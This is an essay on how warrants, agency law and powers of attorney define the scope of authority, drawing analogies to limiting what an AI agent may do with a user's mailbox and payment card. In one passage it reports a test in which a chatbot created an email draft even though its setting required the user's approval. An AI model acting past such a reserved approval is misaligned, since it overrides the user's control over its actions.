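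Of these cases, *Lo-Ji* comes closest to having a person approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. The justice saw most of what the officers took, or at least a sample of it. But he decided quickly, hundreds of times, while the officers waited, and he used a general word when the items became repetitive. The Court had earlier approved a warrant that a judge signed in a movie theater, so it was not objecting to a judge leaving the office. The judge in that earlier case had watched the whole film and made one decision about it before the police acted.

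### Catch-all clauses

Someone drafting a warrant may list all the evidence they can foresee and still want to cover anything they missed. In 1972, investigators in Maryland suspected a lawyer, Peter Andresen, of fraud in the sale of a plot of land called Lot 13T. He had told the buyer that no one else had a claim on the land, though he knew of two. The warrants for his offices listed many kinds of documents about the sale and ended with a phrase that added any "other fruits, instrumentalities and evidence of crime" the investigators did not yet know about.

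Andresen conceded that the rest of the wording was mostly a model of particularity, but argued that the last phrase allowed a search for evidence of any crime. Read alone, it does. The U.S. Supreme Court in *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976) read it as the end of one long sentence whose opening words limited the list to items about Lot 13T. "Crime" therefore meant only the fraud in the sale of that lot, and the phrase allowed a search for unforeseen kinds of evidence of that fraud.

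Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the investigators did not have this interpretation when they searched. He thought their own understanding of the warrant was what mattered. The results give him some support. Investigators took 80 items from the two offices, and by the time of the trial the state had returned 52 of them and the judge had excluded another ten. But they had taken no more than 3% of the files in the law office and less than 5% of those in the other office, so they had not treated the clause as permission to take everything.

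Brennan makes the stronger argument about guidance, because a grammatical reading that judges worked out four years later could not have limited anyone during the search. Such a reading can still determine what the state may keep and use, and for that purpose the majority's reading is the natural one. A drafter can avoid the dispute by putting the limit inside the clause, for example "and other evidence of the false statements about Lot 13T."

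How much even a properly limited clause covers depends on how broadly courts read "evidence of." The trial court admitted papers about a different lot in the same development, and the Supreme Court agreed that the investigators could reasonably have thought them relevant to whether Andresen had intended to deceive the buyer of Lot 13T. The Court also acknowledged that officers must look at least briefly at some innocent papers to find the ones a warrant describes. The person searched therefore loses some privacy even if the warrant is precisely worded and the officers take only what it describes.

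### When the details are in another document

In 1997 Jeff Groh, a federal firearms agent, applied for a warrant to search the Ramirez family's ranch in Montana. A visitor had reported seeing an automatic rifle, grenades and a rocket launcher. The application listed automatic weapons, explosive devices, launchers and receipts for them. But Groh typed a description of the family's two-story blue house on the warrant form instead of the items to seize, in the space meant for those items. The magistrate signed it. The search turned up no illegal weapons, the government brought no charges, and the family sued.

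In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), Groh argued that a magistrate had seen the detailed application, that he himself had told the family what he was looking for, and that his team had stayed within the application's limits. The majority held that none of this made up for the missing description in the warrant. The warrant did not refer to the application, which was under seal and did not accompany it. Without a list of items in the warrant, nobody could be sure that the magistrate had approved every item. He might have found cause to look for weapons but not to go through the family's papers for receipts. Even if the officers limited their search, no judge had required them to.

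The majority also reasoned that a specific warrant lets the people in the house know that the officers have lawful authority and where that authority ends. Groh and Mrs. Ramirez disagreed about what he had said at the door. She recalled only that he was looking for "an explosive device in a box". A written list would have settled the matter. The First Circuit (1979), the federal appeals court for New England, had reasoned similarly in a case about student-loan records. It held that proving every officer understood the search to be narrower than the warrant would not help the government, because the person searched still had no way of knowing that.

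In *Towne*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a warrant to take its details from another document if the warrant expressly referred to it and the document was at hand both when the judge approved the search and when the officers carried it out. The court sent the case back to determine whether Attachment B had met those conditions. If it had, it was part of the warrant, even if no one had physically attached it.

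The request for the Lisbon flight is in the same position as Groh's application, because Gmail's servers never see it.

### Methods and conditions

Courts demand much less detail about how officers will carry out a search. In April 1973 a federal court allowed the FBI to record conversations about stolen goods in the office of a New Jersey businessman, Larry Dalia, for up to 20 days. The order included the room's dimensions, 15 feet by 18, and its position in the building, but not how agents would get the microphone inside. Agents broke in at midnight, spent three hours installing it in the ceiling, and broke in again six weeks later to remove it.

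Dalia argued that the court should have expressly approved the break-ins. He said that entering an office invades a different interest from listening to conversations, because the agents could damage property or look through his belongings. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Dalia v. United States* (1979) that a warrant needs only a neutral magistrate, probable cause, and a particular description of where officers will search and what they may take. Officers generally choose how to carry out the warrant, and courts can later review whether their methods were reasonable. The Court thought express approval would have been an empty formality, since agents can seldom hide a microphone in a room without going in.

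That reasoning is convincing when a step plainly follows from the order, but weaker when several methods would work and some do much more damage than others. The lower appeals court in the same case upheld the search but thought it more prudent for agents to tell the judge when they plan to break in. Later review also depends on somebody learning what happened. The wiretap law required the judge to ensure that the people under surveillance were notified afterwards, and the Supreme Court relied on that requirement when it held secret entry constitutional.

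The Supreme Court also held, in *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), that an anticipatory warrant need not state the event that triggers it. Such a warrant permits a search only after some expected event, typically the delivery of a package that contains something illegal. As Justia reports, the Court reasoned that the Fourth Amendment's text requires a particular description of only two matters, the place and the persons or things. The Justice Department's brief in the case explains that without anticipatory warrants, police would have to either let the delivery go ahead and risk losing the evidence while they applied for a warrant, or seize the package without a warrant and risk having a court exclude it.

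This fits the text but is in some tension with the concern in *Groh* for the resident. A resident who reads an anticipatory warrant that omits its condition can see what the officers may take, but not whether they have come too early. The condition still matters, because there may be no probable cause to search until the package arrives, but the resident has to wait for a court to check whether it was met.

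### What follows from a defect

The usual remedy for a defective warrant is suppression, which means that the prosecution can't use what the officers found as evidence of guilt. This doesn't automatically end the case. Courts adopted this remedy, called the exclusionary rule, mainly to remove the incentive for unlawful searches. The rule may let a guilty person go free, and courts have two main ways of reducing that risk.

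Under a doctrine called severance, a court can strike out the invalid part of a warrant and admit what officers found under the rest. For example, a warrant might properly describe a stolen laptop and then add "and any other property". If officers seized the laptop and some jewelry, the prosecution could use the laptop but not the jewelry. Courts generally refuse to sever when the valid part is only a minor portion of the warrant, or when officers used the whole document as an excuse to rummage. In *Lo-Ji*, the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the warrant properly named two films, but that did not save the search, because the officials had relied on the open-ended part from the start.

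Severance is fair to the prosecution, but it does little to deter overreaching. An officer who adds an unjustified clause to a sound list risks losing only the evidence found under that clause, which the officer would not have had without it. The *Andresen* catch-all shows a milder form of this problem. The state returned the material it should not have taken, but its investigators had already read it.

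The other is the good-faith exception, which the Supreme Court created in *United States v. Leon* (1984). If officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid, the prosecution may still use the evidence. The test is what a reasonable officer would have believed, so an officer's sincere belief is not enough. *Massachusetts v. Sheppard*, which the Court decided with *Leon*, is an example. Police had asked for a properly limited search using an unsuitable form, and the judge assured them that he would correct it but failed to do so properly.

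The objection to *Leon* is that it gives police less reason to draft warrants carefully. If a court will admit the evidence anyway, the police lose little when a warrant is somewhat too broad, and the judge who signs it has less reason to read it closely. A court can also decide the case on good faith without ruling on the warrant's wording, so other drafters don't learn whether that wording was acceptable.

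Defenders of the exception reply that suppression can deter only people who had a reason to act differently. An officer who gets a judge's approval and follows the warrant has done what the law requires, and punishing that officer for the judge's error won't make the next search more lawful. Under *Leon*, the exception does not cover a warrant so deficient on its face that no officer could reasonably presume it valid, which may be the case when it fails to specify the place to be searched or the things to be seized. The Ninth Circuit describes such a warrant as one that leaves officers guessing about their task.

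The reply is persuasive about officers who carry out a warrant that somebody else wrote, but less so when the same officer drafts the warrant and leads the search, as Groh did. He asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages if they could reasonably have thought their conduct lawful, the same standard as in *Leon*. The majority refused because he had written the defective warrant himself and a glance would have revealed the problem. Most overbroad warrants have less obvious defects than Groh's, which described the house where it should have listed the weapons to be seized. When only a clause or two is too broad, the good-faith exception will often apply, and the objection to it is strong in those cases.

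Seven justices agreed that the search of the Ramirez ranch was unconstitutional, but two of them would have given Groh immunity. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Groh had made a clerical error after describing the items correctly twice, and that people are bad at spotting their own mistakes. Nobody had relied on the error, since the team searched for what the application listed and seized nothing. Kennedy feared that the ruling would make police focus more on getting forms right than on people's rights. The majority answered that the right at stake was the right to have a magistrate set the limits of a search, and that an officer who doesn't read the warrant can't protect that right. It also noted that Groh faced no emergency.

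All of these remedies come after the search. A court can exclude a letter from a trial or order its return, but the officers will still have read it. With an AI agent, even less may be reversible, because a later ruling can't recall an email or a payment. The wording of the grant, and whatever enforces it while the agent is acting, therefore matter more for agents than for the police.

### How much precision courts expect

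A warrant has to be more specific when the search would expose something more sensitive, and when the people who wrote and issued it could have known more. This is a working rule that fits the results of the cases, though no single decision lays it down as a formula.

The first part explains why "cases of whiskey" was enough in *Steele* while a much longer list failed in *Stanford*. Whiskey in an unlicensed garage reveals little about its owner beyond the offense, but officers have to read a person's books and letters to sort them, and can learn a great deal about the person from them.

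The second part explains *Garrison*, in which the police had made reasonable inquiries and had no sign of a second apartment. It also explains why the First Circuit ruled against the government in *United States v. John C. Roche* (1980). The investigators were interested in automobile insurance and could have limited the warrant to papers about that, but the warrant covered other insurance records too. Drawing on a 2025 opinion from the state's supreme court, Michigan Courts gives the general test as whether it was reasonable to expect a more specific description at that stage of the investigation. A generic description can pass if it is as particular as the evidence allows, but a broader warrant needs stronger evidence.

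Without the last condition, an officer who had investigated less could always ask to search more. An officer who doesn't know the details can be excused for describing something generally, but must still have good reason to look for it. When the material is sensitive and the officer knows little, the two parts of the rule conflict, and it is usually sensible to find out more before searching or to start with a smaller search.

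A user can often do the same with an AI agent by granting access in stages. The user who wants a flight to Lisbon can't say at first which airline will send the receipt. But the agent doesn't need to open the mailbox until it has bought the ticket, and by then the user can name the airline.

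## Search warrants for computers, phones and location records

When officers have a warrant to search for a physical object, they may look only in places where it could fit, even if the warrant doesn't say so. Police searching for a rifle can't open a spice box. Granick points out in *Making Warrants Great Again*, a 2026 paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that digital searches have no such limit. A message about selling the rifle could be anywhere on a phone, and officers may have to look through everything to find it.

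A search of "everything" on a phone covers a great deal of material. In *Riley v. California* (2014), which generally requires police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, the Supreme Court noted that 16 gigabytes can hold millions of pages of text. Google now gives users nearly that much storage for free. A single account may hold love letters, tax returns, medical records, search terms and a log of the owner's movements, along with conversations with people who aren't suspected of anything.

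Filing cabinets also mix relevant and irrelevant papers, but the investigators in *Andresen* could sort them on the spot and leave most behind. With computers, police usually take the device, copy its contents and search the copy later, because a thorough search takes special equipment and a long time, and connecting a disk in the ordinary way can change the dates on its files. Courts have mostly accepted this practice, so the police have all the data before anyone has decided which of it they may look at.

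Granick accepts that taking too much is often reasonable at the start, since the alternative is officers staying in someone's home for weeks. She argues that limits on what happens afterwards are therefore essential. As an advocate, she wants more of these limits than most courts require, but the courts she cites describe the process in much the same way.

An AI agent looking for a receipt in a full inbox is in a similar position. But software can sometimes narrow the search before anyone reads anything. In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Green*, the suspect had used the file-sharing program uTorrent. Police had a warrant for all the computer hardware in the home, but they used a forensic tool to find the devices with uTorrent on them and left the rest. An agent can similarly search for one airline's email address instead of opening messages in order.

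### Limits on what investigators may keep and use

In 2003, Major League Baseball players took drug tests on the understanding that the results would be anonymous. The league and the players' union wanted to know how common drug use was. A company called Comprehensive Drug Testing kept records that linked names to results.

Federal agents investigating a steroid supplier had probable cause concerning ten baseball players. A magistrate let them search a drug-testing company's computers and copy more than those ten players' records if necessary, on the condition that trained computer staff, rather than the investigators, sorted the material. Instead, the lead investigator looked through a directory containing the drug test results of hundreds of players. The government argued that those results were in plain view once an agent had opened the directory.

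In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that opening a file puts everything in it in plain view, and upheld orders to return the seized data. Under that argument, a warrant for ten people's records would in practice cover every record stored beside them.

An earlier, 2009 version of the opinion also set procedures for future digital warrants. Magistrates were to require the government to give up the plain-view argument, have someone outside the investigation sort the data, and return or destroy whatever the warrant did not cover. In the 2010 version, these procedures appear only in a concurring opinion, so they are advisory.

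Scholars disagree about whether magistrates have the power to impose such conditions. Granick cites Orin Kerr for the view that their authority to regulate a search in advance is narrow, and Paul Ohm for the opposite view. *Dalia* gives Kerr some support, since the Supreme Court held there that officers generally choose how to carry out a warrant. But *Dalia* concerned breaking into an office to plant a microphone, which is a step towards a search. Sorting a copied disk is the search itself, so a rule about who does the sorting also determines what the investigators get to see.

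Limits on use are weak in practice because they apply to people who already have the data. The agents in the baseball case ignored a written condition. Granick reports that some police departments keep seized data indefinitely and consult it in later investigations, because storage is cheap. She recommends logging every query investigators run so that a judge can check whether they stayed within the warrant. Logging doesn't prevent a bad search, but without it the data's owner may never learn that one happened.

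### Limits by category and date

A court can also require the warrant itself to state which data officers may search. In *People v. Carson* (2025), the Michigan Supreme Court considered a warrant to search the phone of a man suspected of stealing from a neighbor's safes. The warrant covered messages, pictures, videos and, in effect, any other data on the phone. Its only real limit was a reference to the crimes under investigation, and the court held that this did not make the warrant particular enough.

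A narrower warrant might have covered the suspect's messages in the weeks around the theft and any photographs of the stolen property. Granick recommends similar limits for online accounts, and wants the company storing the data to apply them before handing anything over. The police would then receive only the data the warrant covers, and wouldn't have to be trusted to leave the rest unread.

Investigators object that suspects can disguise or hide files, so a search confined to one folder or one month may miss the evidence. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a broad search in *Green* in 2021. Someone had used a home's internet connection to share child sexual abuse images, and the police did not know from which device. The court held that the police had probable cause to search every device in the home, and that the warrant did not have to specify a date, a type of file or a program.

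The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Images of child abuse are illegal whatever their date, so they resemble the cases of whiskey in *Steele*. Evidence of a theft is likely to consist of ordinary messages whose significance is clear only in context, and the same phone holds thousands of others that the state has no reason to read. Limiting a warrant by date and category is therefore most useful in cases like *Carson*.

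### The protester's devices

On 31 July 2021, activists in Colorado Springs marched for affordable housing. Police tackled one of the leaders, Shaun Walls. Another marcher, Jacqueline Armendariz, then dropped her bicycle in front of an officer running towards the scene or, as the police alleged, threw it at him. He dodged it and kept going.

The police investigated Armendariz for attempted assault. They got a warrant to search her apartment and took three phones, two computers and an external hard drive. Two days later, a detective drafted a warrant for the data on those devices. Another warrant required Facebook to hand over a week of posts, events and private chats from the Chinook Center, a nonprofit that had helped organize the march.

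One part of the warrant for Armendariz's data covered photos, videos, messages, emails and location data from 5 June to 7 August that were "determined to be relevant to this investigation". The other allowed a search, with no date limit, for 26 words, including "police", "bike", "protest", "housing", "human", "right" and "Sam".

Armendariz and the Chinook Center sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. In *Armendariz v. City of Colorado Springs*, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, revived the claims over her data and the Facebook records. It held that a warrant for a digital device needs a "limiting principle", which confines the search to evidence of specific crimes or to specific types of material. The list of words did not supply one, because it would turn up a discussion of any protest, any use of the word "pig", even for the animal, and any sentence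 with the word "right".

The list was particular in the sense that a computer could run it without anyone exercising judgment. But it was far too broad, like the warrant for all of John Entick's papers.

The part with dates had nearly the opposite fault, because it set a time limit but left officers to decide what was relevant. A date range is a useful limit only if it fits the crime. The detective justified the nine-week period by saying it would cover planning beforehand and boasting afterwards. That would be reasonable for a conspiracy, but the court described the alleged assault as spontaneous, so it is hard to see what planning there could have been in June.

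A civil suit can provide a remedy for searches that the exclusionary rule doesn't cover. Armendariz pleaded guilty to obstructing an officer, so there was no trial from which a judge could exclude her data. The threat of damages may also make officers draft warrants more carefully. But the remedy is slow and uncertain. The Tenth Circuit decided only that the claims could proceed, assuming the plaintiffs' account was true. The opinion's introduction grants the officers immunity for the warrant to seize the devices, but its detailed discussion denies it. Armendariz alleges that the police and the FBI still have copies of her data, and she lost her claim against the FBI because she had not argued it properly on appeal.

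### Chatrie and the geofence warrant

The police in Armendariz's case knew whose devices they wanted, but sometimes police know only where and when a crime took place. They can then draw a virtual boundary around the scene, called a geofence, and get a warrant that requires a company to identify the phones inside it. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019. At about 4:50 p.m., a man with a gun took $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. The police learned nothing more, and on 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant.

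Investigators wanted data from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, could place it within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. The warrant covered a 150-meter radius around the credit union and followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement.

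| Step | What Google handed over | Users | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | 19 | The warrant, by place and time |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | 9 | The officers |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 | The officers |

One of the three names was Okello Chatrie's. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it. The warrant gave the officers almost no guidance on how to choose among the 19 users. Under it, they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime.

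The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google two hours of location data. The full court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. It affirmed the conviction in one sentence, and its judges added eight concurring opinions and a dissent, according to the *Geofence Warrants Casebook Update* (2026).

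On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that getting seven days of a suspect's phone locations from a wireless carrier was a search. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer, and that a grace period would be unworkable. If six hours did not count as a search, an officer might ask for one six-hour period and then, after a half-hour gap, another.

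The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, but the majority gave that choice little weight. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not disclose how often Google would record their location, or that the police might get it. In the majority's view, people don't give up their privacy by using their phones in the ordinary way.

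Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that this was a search, but for a different reason. He thought the records were Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. In his view, Chatrie still owned the records after storing them with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joining parts of his opinion. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case because the evidence would be admitted anyway under the good-faith exception, and because Google had since moved Location History onto users' devices and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, he argued that the police had obtained a short record, centered on a public place, about someone who had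 opted in. Barrett did not object to hearing the case but agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

Alito was probably right that Chatrie himself will gain nothing. His point about the public place is weaker. The circle also included the church, and Google's data at the second step had no geographic limit and showed people going to homes, a school and a hospital. The majority added that the circle existed only because it was set in a warrant. If such a request were not a search, the police would not need a warrant, and nothing in the Fourth Amendment would limit how much data they could demand.

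### Whether the warrant was valid

The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step was particular enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have decided part of that question immediately. She considered the second and third steps unlawful because officers, not a magistrate, decided whose data to expand and whom to name. The warrant gave the officers no criteria for these decisions and required them only to try to narrow the list.

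The officers' use of this freedom supports her. They first asked Google for the expanded data and account details of all 19 users, which the warrant would have allowed, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The only check on the officers was a private company that had no duty to protect its users in this way and was in no position to judge probable cause.

Chatrie also objects to the first step, arguing that Google had to look through the records of all 500 million users to find the 19. He compares this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them might hold contraband. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted a similar argument in 2024 and called geofence warrants "modern-day general warrants", unlawful however carefully they are drafted. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Supreme Court's decision seems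 to leave that view intact. It adds that the argument would also rule out requests to identify every phone that connected to a cell tower during a murder, or everyone who searched for a particular poison before a poisoning.

The comparison with safe deposit boxes is imperfect because a person who opens a box sees what is in it, whereas Google's software checked millions of records and showed the police only the matches. Unlike the North Briton warrant, the first step also left the officers nothing to decide, because a phone was either inside the circle during that hour or not. Jackson's objection to the later steps therefore seems stronger than Chatrie's objection to the first.

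The first step may still have been too broad, because the police had no reason to suspect any one of the 19. The government replies that the police had probable cause to believe Google's records would help solve the crime. That is true, but it would be true of almost any crime committed near people with phones. A smaller circle or a shorter period would have exposed fewer people, and the police had some basis for narrowing both, since they knew where the robber had come from and when he arrived.

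Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad. The court had not yet ruled when Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* reported on 20 October 2026 that it had scheduled argument.

### Hacking warrants in Britain

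English judges have considered the similar problem of how a warrant can cover people nobody can yet name. Under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can issue a warrant for interference with "property" specified in the warrant. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, used such warrants to hack computers and phones. The campaign group Privacy International argued that some were so loosely worded that they amounted to general warrants.

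The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled against the group in February 2016. It did not think eighteenth-century hostility to general warrants was any guide to a modern statute on national security. The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom first had to decide whether other courts could review the tribunal's rulings (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2022). It held that they could, and the dispute went back to the High Court.

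In the High Court case *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), Lord Justice Bean and Mrs Justice Farbey ruled for Privacy International. They traced the rule against general warrants to cases such as *Entick* and treated it as a basic principle of the common law, which Parliament can override only in clear words. Section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 contained no such words, so a warrant under it must be specific enough for officials to tell from the warrant itself which property it covers, without relying on their own judgment.

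A warrant can pass this test without naming anyone. A warrant for the phones of everyone on an embassy's published staff list would probably pass, even if the list changed next month, because anyone can check who is on it. A warrant for the phones of anyone plotting a terrorist attack would not, even if the plotters were fewer than the embassy's staff, because the official carrying out the warrant would have to decide who was plotting.

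The test also gives different results for different parts of the geofence warrant. Anyone with the warrant and Google's data could have worked out which phones were inside the circle, but not which nine users the officers would pick.

Like Lord Mansfield's reasoning in 1765, the ruling left Parliament free to allow broader warrants. Parliament has done so to some extent in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which now governs most hacking by the intelligence services. The Act expressly permits a warrant against a group of people who share a common purpose or activity, but a senior judge ordinarily has to approve the minister's decision to issue it.

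### Specifying everything at the start, or authorizing in stages

In all these cases, somebody had to authorize a search before knowing what it would find. One approach is to write every limit into the original authorization, including a rule for any later choices. The other is to authorize only what the known facts support, and to require a new decision once the search has turned up more facts.

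Setting the limits at the start takes only one decision, and whoever makes it hasn't yet seen any of the data, so is less tempted to stretch the limits. The Virginia magistrate could have limited the second step to phones that came from the direction of the church shortly before 4:50 and left soon afterwards. But that rule might have missed an accomplice. The robber's note claimed he had "boys on the lookout" outside, and a lookout's phone might have arrived earlier, from another direction, and stayed put.

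Authorizing in stages deals with this better. After the first step, the officers could have gone back to the magistrate with 19 unnamed tracks and explained what was suspicious about nine of them. The magistrate could have accepted some and refused others, including any belonging to people who had merely been at the church. The usual objection is delay, but the police had already taken 25 days to apply for the warrant, and another application would have added little. When time is short, as in a kidnapping, the law already makes exceptions for emergencies.

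The magistrate approved all three steps of the geofence warrant at once, before anyone knew whom the later steps would affect. Dividing the warrant into steps therefore made the authorization look more gradual and careful than it was.

A fresh decision also has to rest on new information. The police in Colorado Springs got two warrants, one to seize Armendariz's devices and one to search them. They had learned little in between, and the second affidavit largely repeated the first, with additions about Walls and the politics of the Chinook Center. A judge still signed the second warrant, so the extra review gave Armendariz little additional protection.

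Stages can make matters worse if investigators exceed the limits of one stage and use what they find to justify the next. In the baseball case, agents used the results they had seen in the directory to apply for further warrants. Granick cites *State v. Serrano* (2023) for the rule that police cannot base another warrant on irrelevant information they come across in a lawful digital search.

A user can apply the same approach to an agent with access to an inbox. The agent might first list the senders, dates and subject lines of messages that could contain the Lisbon receipt, without opening any of them. The user then picks one, and the agent opens it and saves the attachment. This adds one decision, which the user makes with information that wasn't available when the task began. It works only if the software withholds the text of the messages until the user has chosen. Otherwise the user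 is relying on the agent's restraint, as Google's users had to rely on the restraint of the police.

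## Private grants of authority: agency, powers of attorney and consent

Most people who give someone else authority do so without a judge. For example, a shop owner hires a manager, or an elderly man signs a document that lets his daughter pay his bills. In law, the person who gives the authority is the principal, and the person who acts on it is the agent. An agent in this older sense is a human or a company that must act loyally for the principal and under the principal's control.

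The standard American account of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts don't have to follow it but often do. The Restatement requires much less detail from a principal than the Fourth Amendment requires from a magistrate.

### What an agent may infer

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct state or imply, and anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. That authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the circumstances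 and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Suppose the user who wants a flight to Lisbon for under $400 asks a human assistant to book it. If the airline requires a passport number to complete the booking, the assistant has implied authority to provide it, even though the request doesn't mention a passport. The assistant may not pay $420, even for a much better flight, because an express limit overrides anything the assistant might infer. The assistant also may not book a hotel, even though the traveler probably needs one, because buying the ticket doesn't require it.

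Because the test applies when the agent acts, the authority can shrink without a formal withdrawal. If the user mentions in passing that the trip is off, the assistant no longer has authority to buy the ticket.

The Restatement's commentary also describes acts that an agent should doubt the principal wanted, even when the instructions leave room for discretion. They include crimes, gifts of the principal's property, and steps with serious legal effects of their own, such as pledging the property as security for a loan. A reasonable agent would infer permission for small acts more readily than for large ones.

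Michael and Roesner's test of the Claude chatbot involved the same kind of inference. The chatbot created an email draft while its setting required approval. A human assistant would have had trouble defending this, because the user had expressly reserved the decision and asking would have taken a few seconds. The best defense would be that the prompt had asked for that draft, so the request was itself the approval.

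Older agency law also distinguished general agents from special agents. The second Restatement, of 1958, defined a general agent, such as a shop manager, as one authorized to conduct a series of transactions involving continuity of service. A special agent, such as a neighbor asked to sell one car, was authorized to conduct a single transaction, or several without that continuity.

The difference affected outsiders. If a shop owner privately forbade the manager to order more than $1,000 of stock, and the manager ordered $3,000 from a supplier who didn't know about the limit, the owner usually had to pay. Managers ordinarily order stock, so the supplier had no reason to ask. Someone buying a car from the neighbor had more reason to check what the owner had agreed to. Modern courts usually reach such results through apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the outsider to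 reasonably believe.

A user who sends an AI agent to buy one airline ticket intends it to be a special agent, but giving it a credit card and full access to a mailbox would let it act as a general one. The airline receives a valid card number and a completed form. A court might apply apparent authority or treat the agent's clicks as the user's own. Either way, the user is unlikely to get out of the purchase by showing that the agent exceeded a $400 limit the airline never saw.

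### Powers that need express words

Implied authority has limits that no reasonable interpretation can remove. A power of attorney is a signed document that authorizes someone to act for the signer, often in matters of money and property and often after the signer has lost the capacity to decide. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a model state law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006, lets a person grant authority over a whole subject, such as banking or real estate, by naming it, or over many subjects with one general phrase.

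General wording does not confer the powers listed in section 201. Under the version in the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant*, an agent may use such a power "only if the power of attorney expressly grants the agent the authority". The uniform text lists these:

- creating, amending, revoking or terminating a trust during the principal's lifetime
- making a gift
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, which determine who takes jointly owned property when one owner dies
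- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, for example on a life insurance policy
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else
- waiving the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor benefit under a retirement plan
- exercising powers the principal holds on behalf of other people, where the principal may delegate them
- disclaiming property, such as an inheritance.

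According to the explanatory note in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1404*, the Act requires banks and others to accept an agent's authority and, in exchange, doesn't make them investigate the agent. It therefore needs other safeguards, including a stricter rule for powers that an agent could use to squander the principal's property or change who inherits it.

Most of the listed acts can enrich someone other than the principal, sometimes the agent, and may come to light only after the principal has died or can no longer object. A daughter gains nothing by paying her father's electricity bill, but she would gain by naming herself the beneficiary of his insurance. Delegation is listed for a different reason, since the father chose his daughter to act for him, not someone she might pick.

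Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a listed power can be limited even when the document grants it expressly. Unless the document says otherwise, an agent with general authority to make gifts can give each recipient only up to the yearly amount exempt from federal gift tax. The gifts must also fit the principal's objectives as the agent knows them or, if the agent doesn't know them, the principal's best interest. The Act's optional form has the principal initial each listed power separately, next to a warning about its effects.

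The rule can block actions the principal would have wanted. If a man who gives his grandchildren money every year has a stroke, and his power of attorney doesn't mention gifts, his daughter can't continue them without going to court. The list also does little to stop an agent from stealing, because paying bills already requires access to the bank account. It mainly keeps honest agents from guessing about serious matters, and it means a dishonest agent can't use a guess as an excuse.

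Under a related model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015, an email company has to give a person's agent the content of messages only if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over it. General authority is enough for a catalog of the messages, which shows who wrote to whom and when. A user who lets an AI agent list senders and dates but not open the messages makes the same distinction.

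### Consent to a search

Police don't need a warrant when someone with authority over a place freely agrees to a search, so courts have had to decide how much a brief spoken consent covers. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), an officer overheard Enio Jimeno apparently arranging a drug deal on a public telephone, followed his car and stopped him for a traffic violation. The officer told Jimeno that he suspected the car contained narcotics and that Jimeno could refuse a search. Jimeno said he had nothing to hide and gave permission. The officer found a kilogram of cocaine in a folded paper bag on the car's floor.

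The Florida courts excluded the cocaine because Jimeno's consent to a search of the car was not specific consent to open the bag. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. It asked what "the typical reasonable person" would have understood by the exchange. Jimeno knew what the officer was looking for and set no limit, and people generally carry drugs in some kind of container. The Court refused to require separate permission for each container, but said that consent to search a trunk very likely doesn't extend to breaking open a locked briefcase inside.

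Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, argued that people expect more privacy in a closed bag than in a car's interior, so consent to search the car is at best ambiguous about the bag. He thought the officer should have asked again, because the answer would have shown whether the driver meant to allow it. He also rejected the argument about where people keep drugs, reasoning that couriers sometimes hide them on their bodies, yet nobody thinks a driver who agrees to a car search has agreed to a body search.

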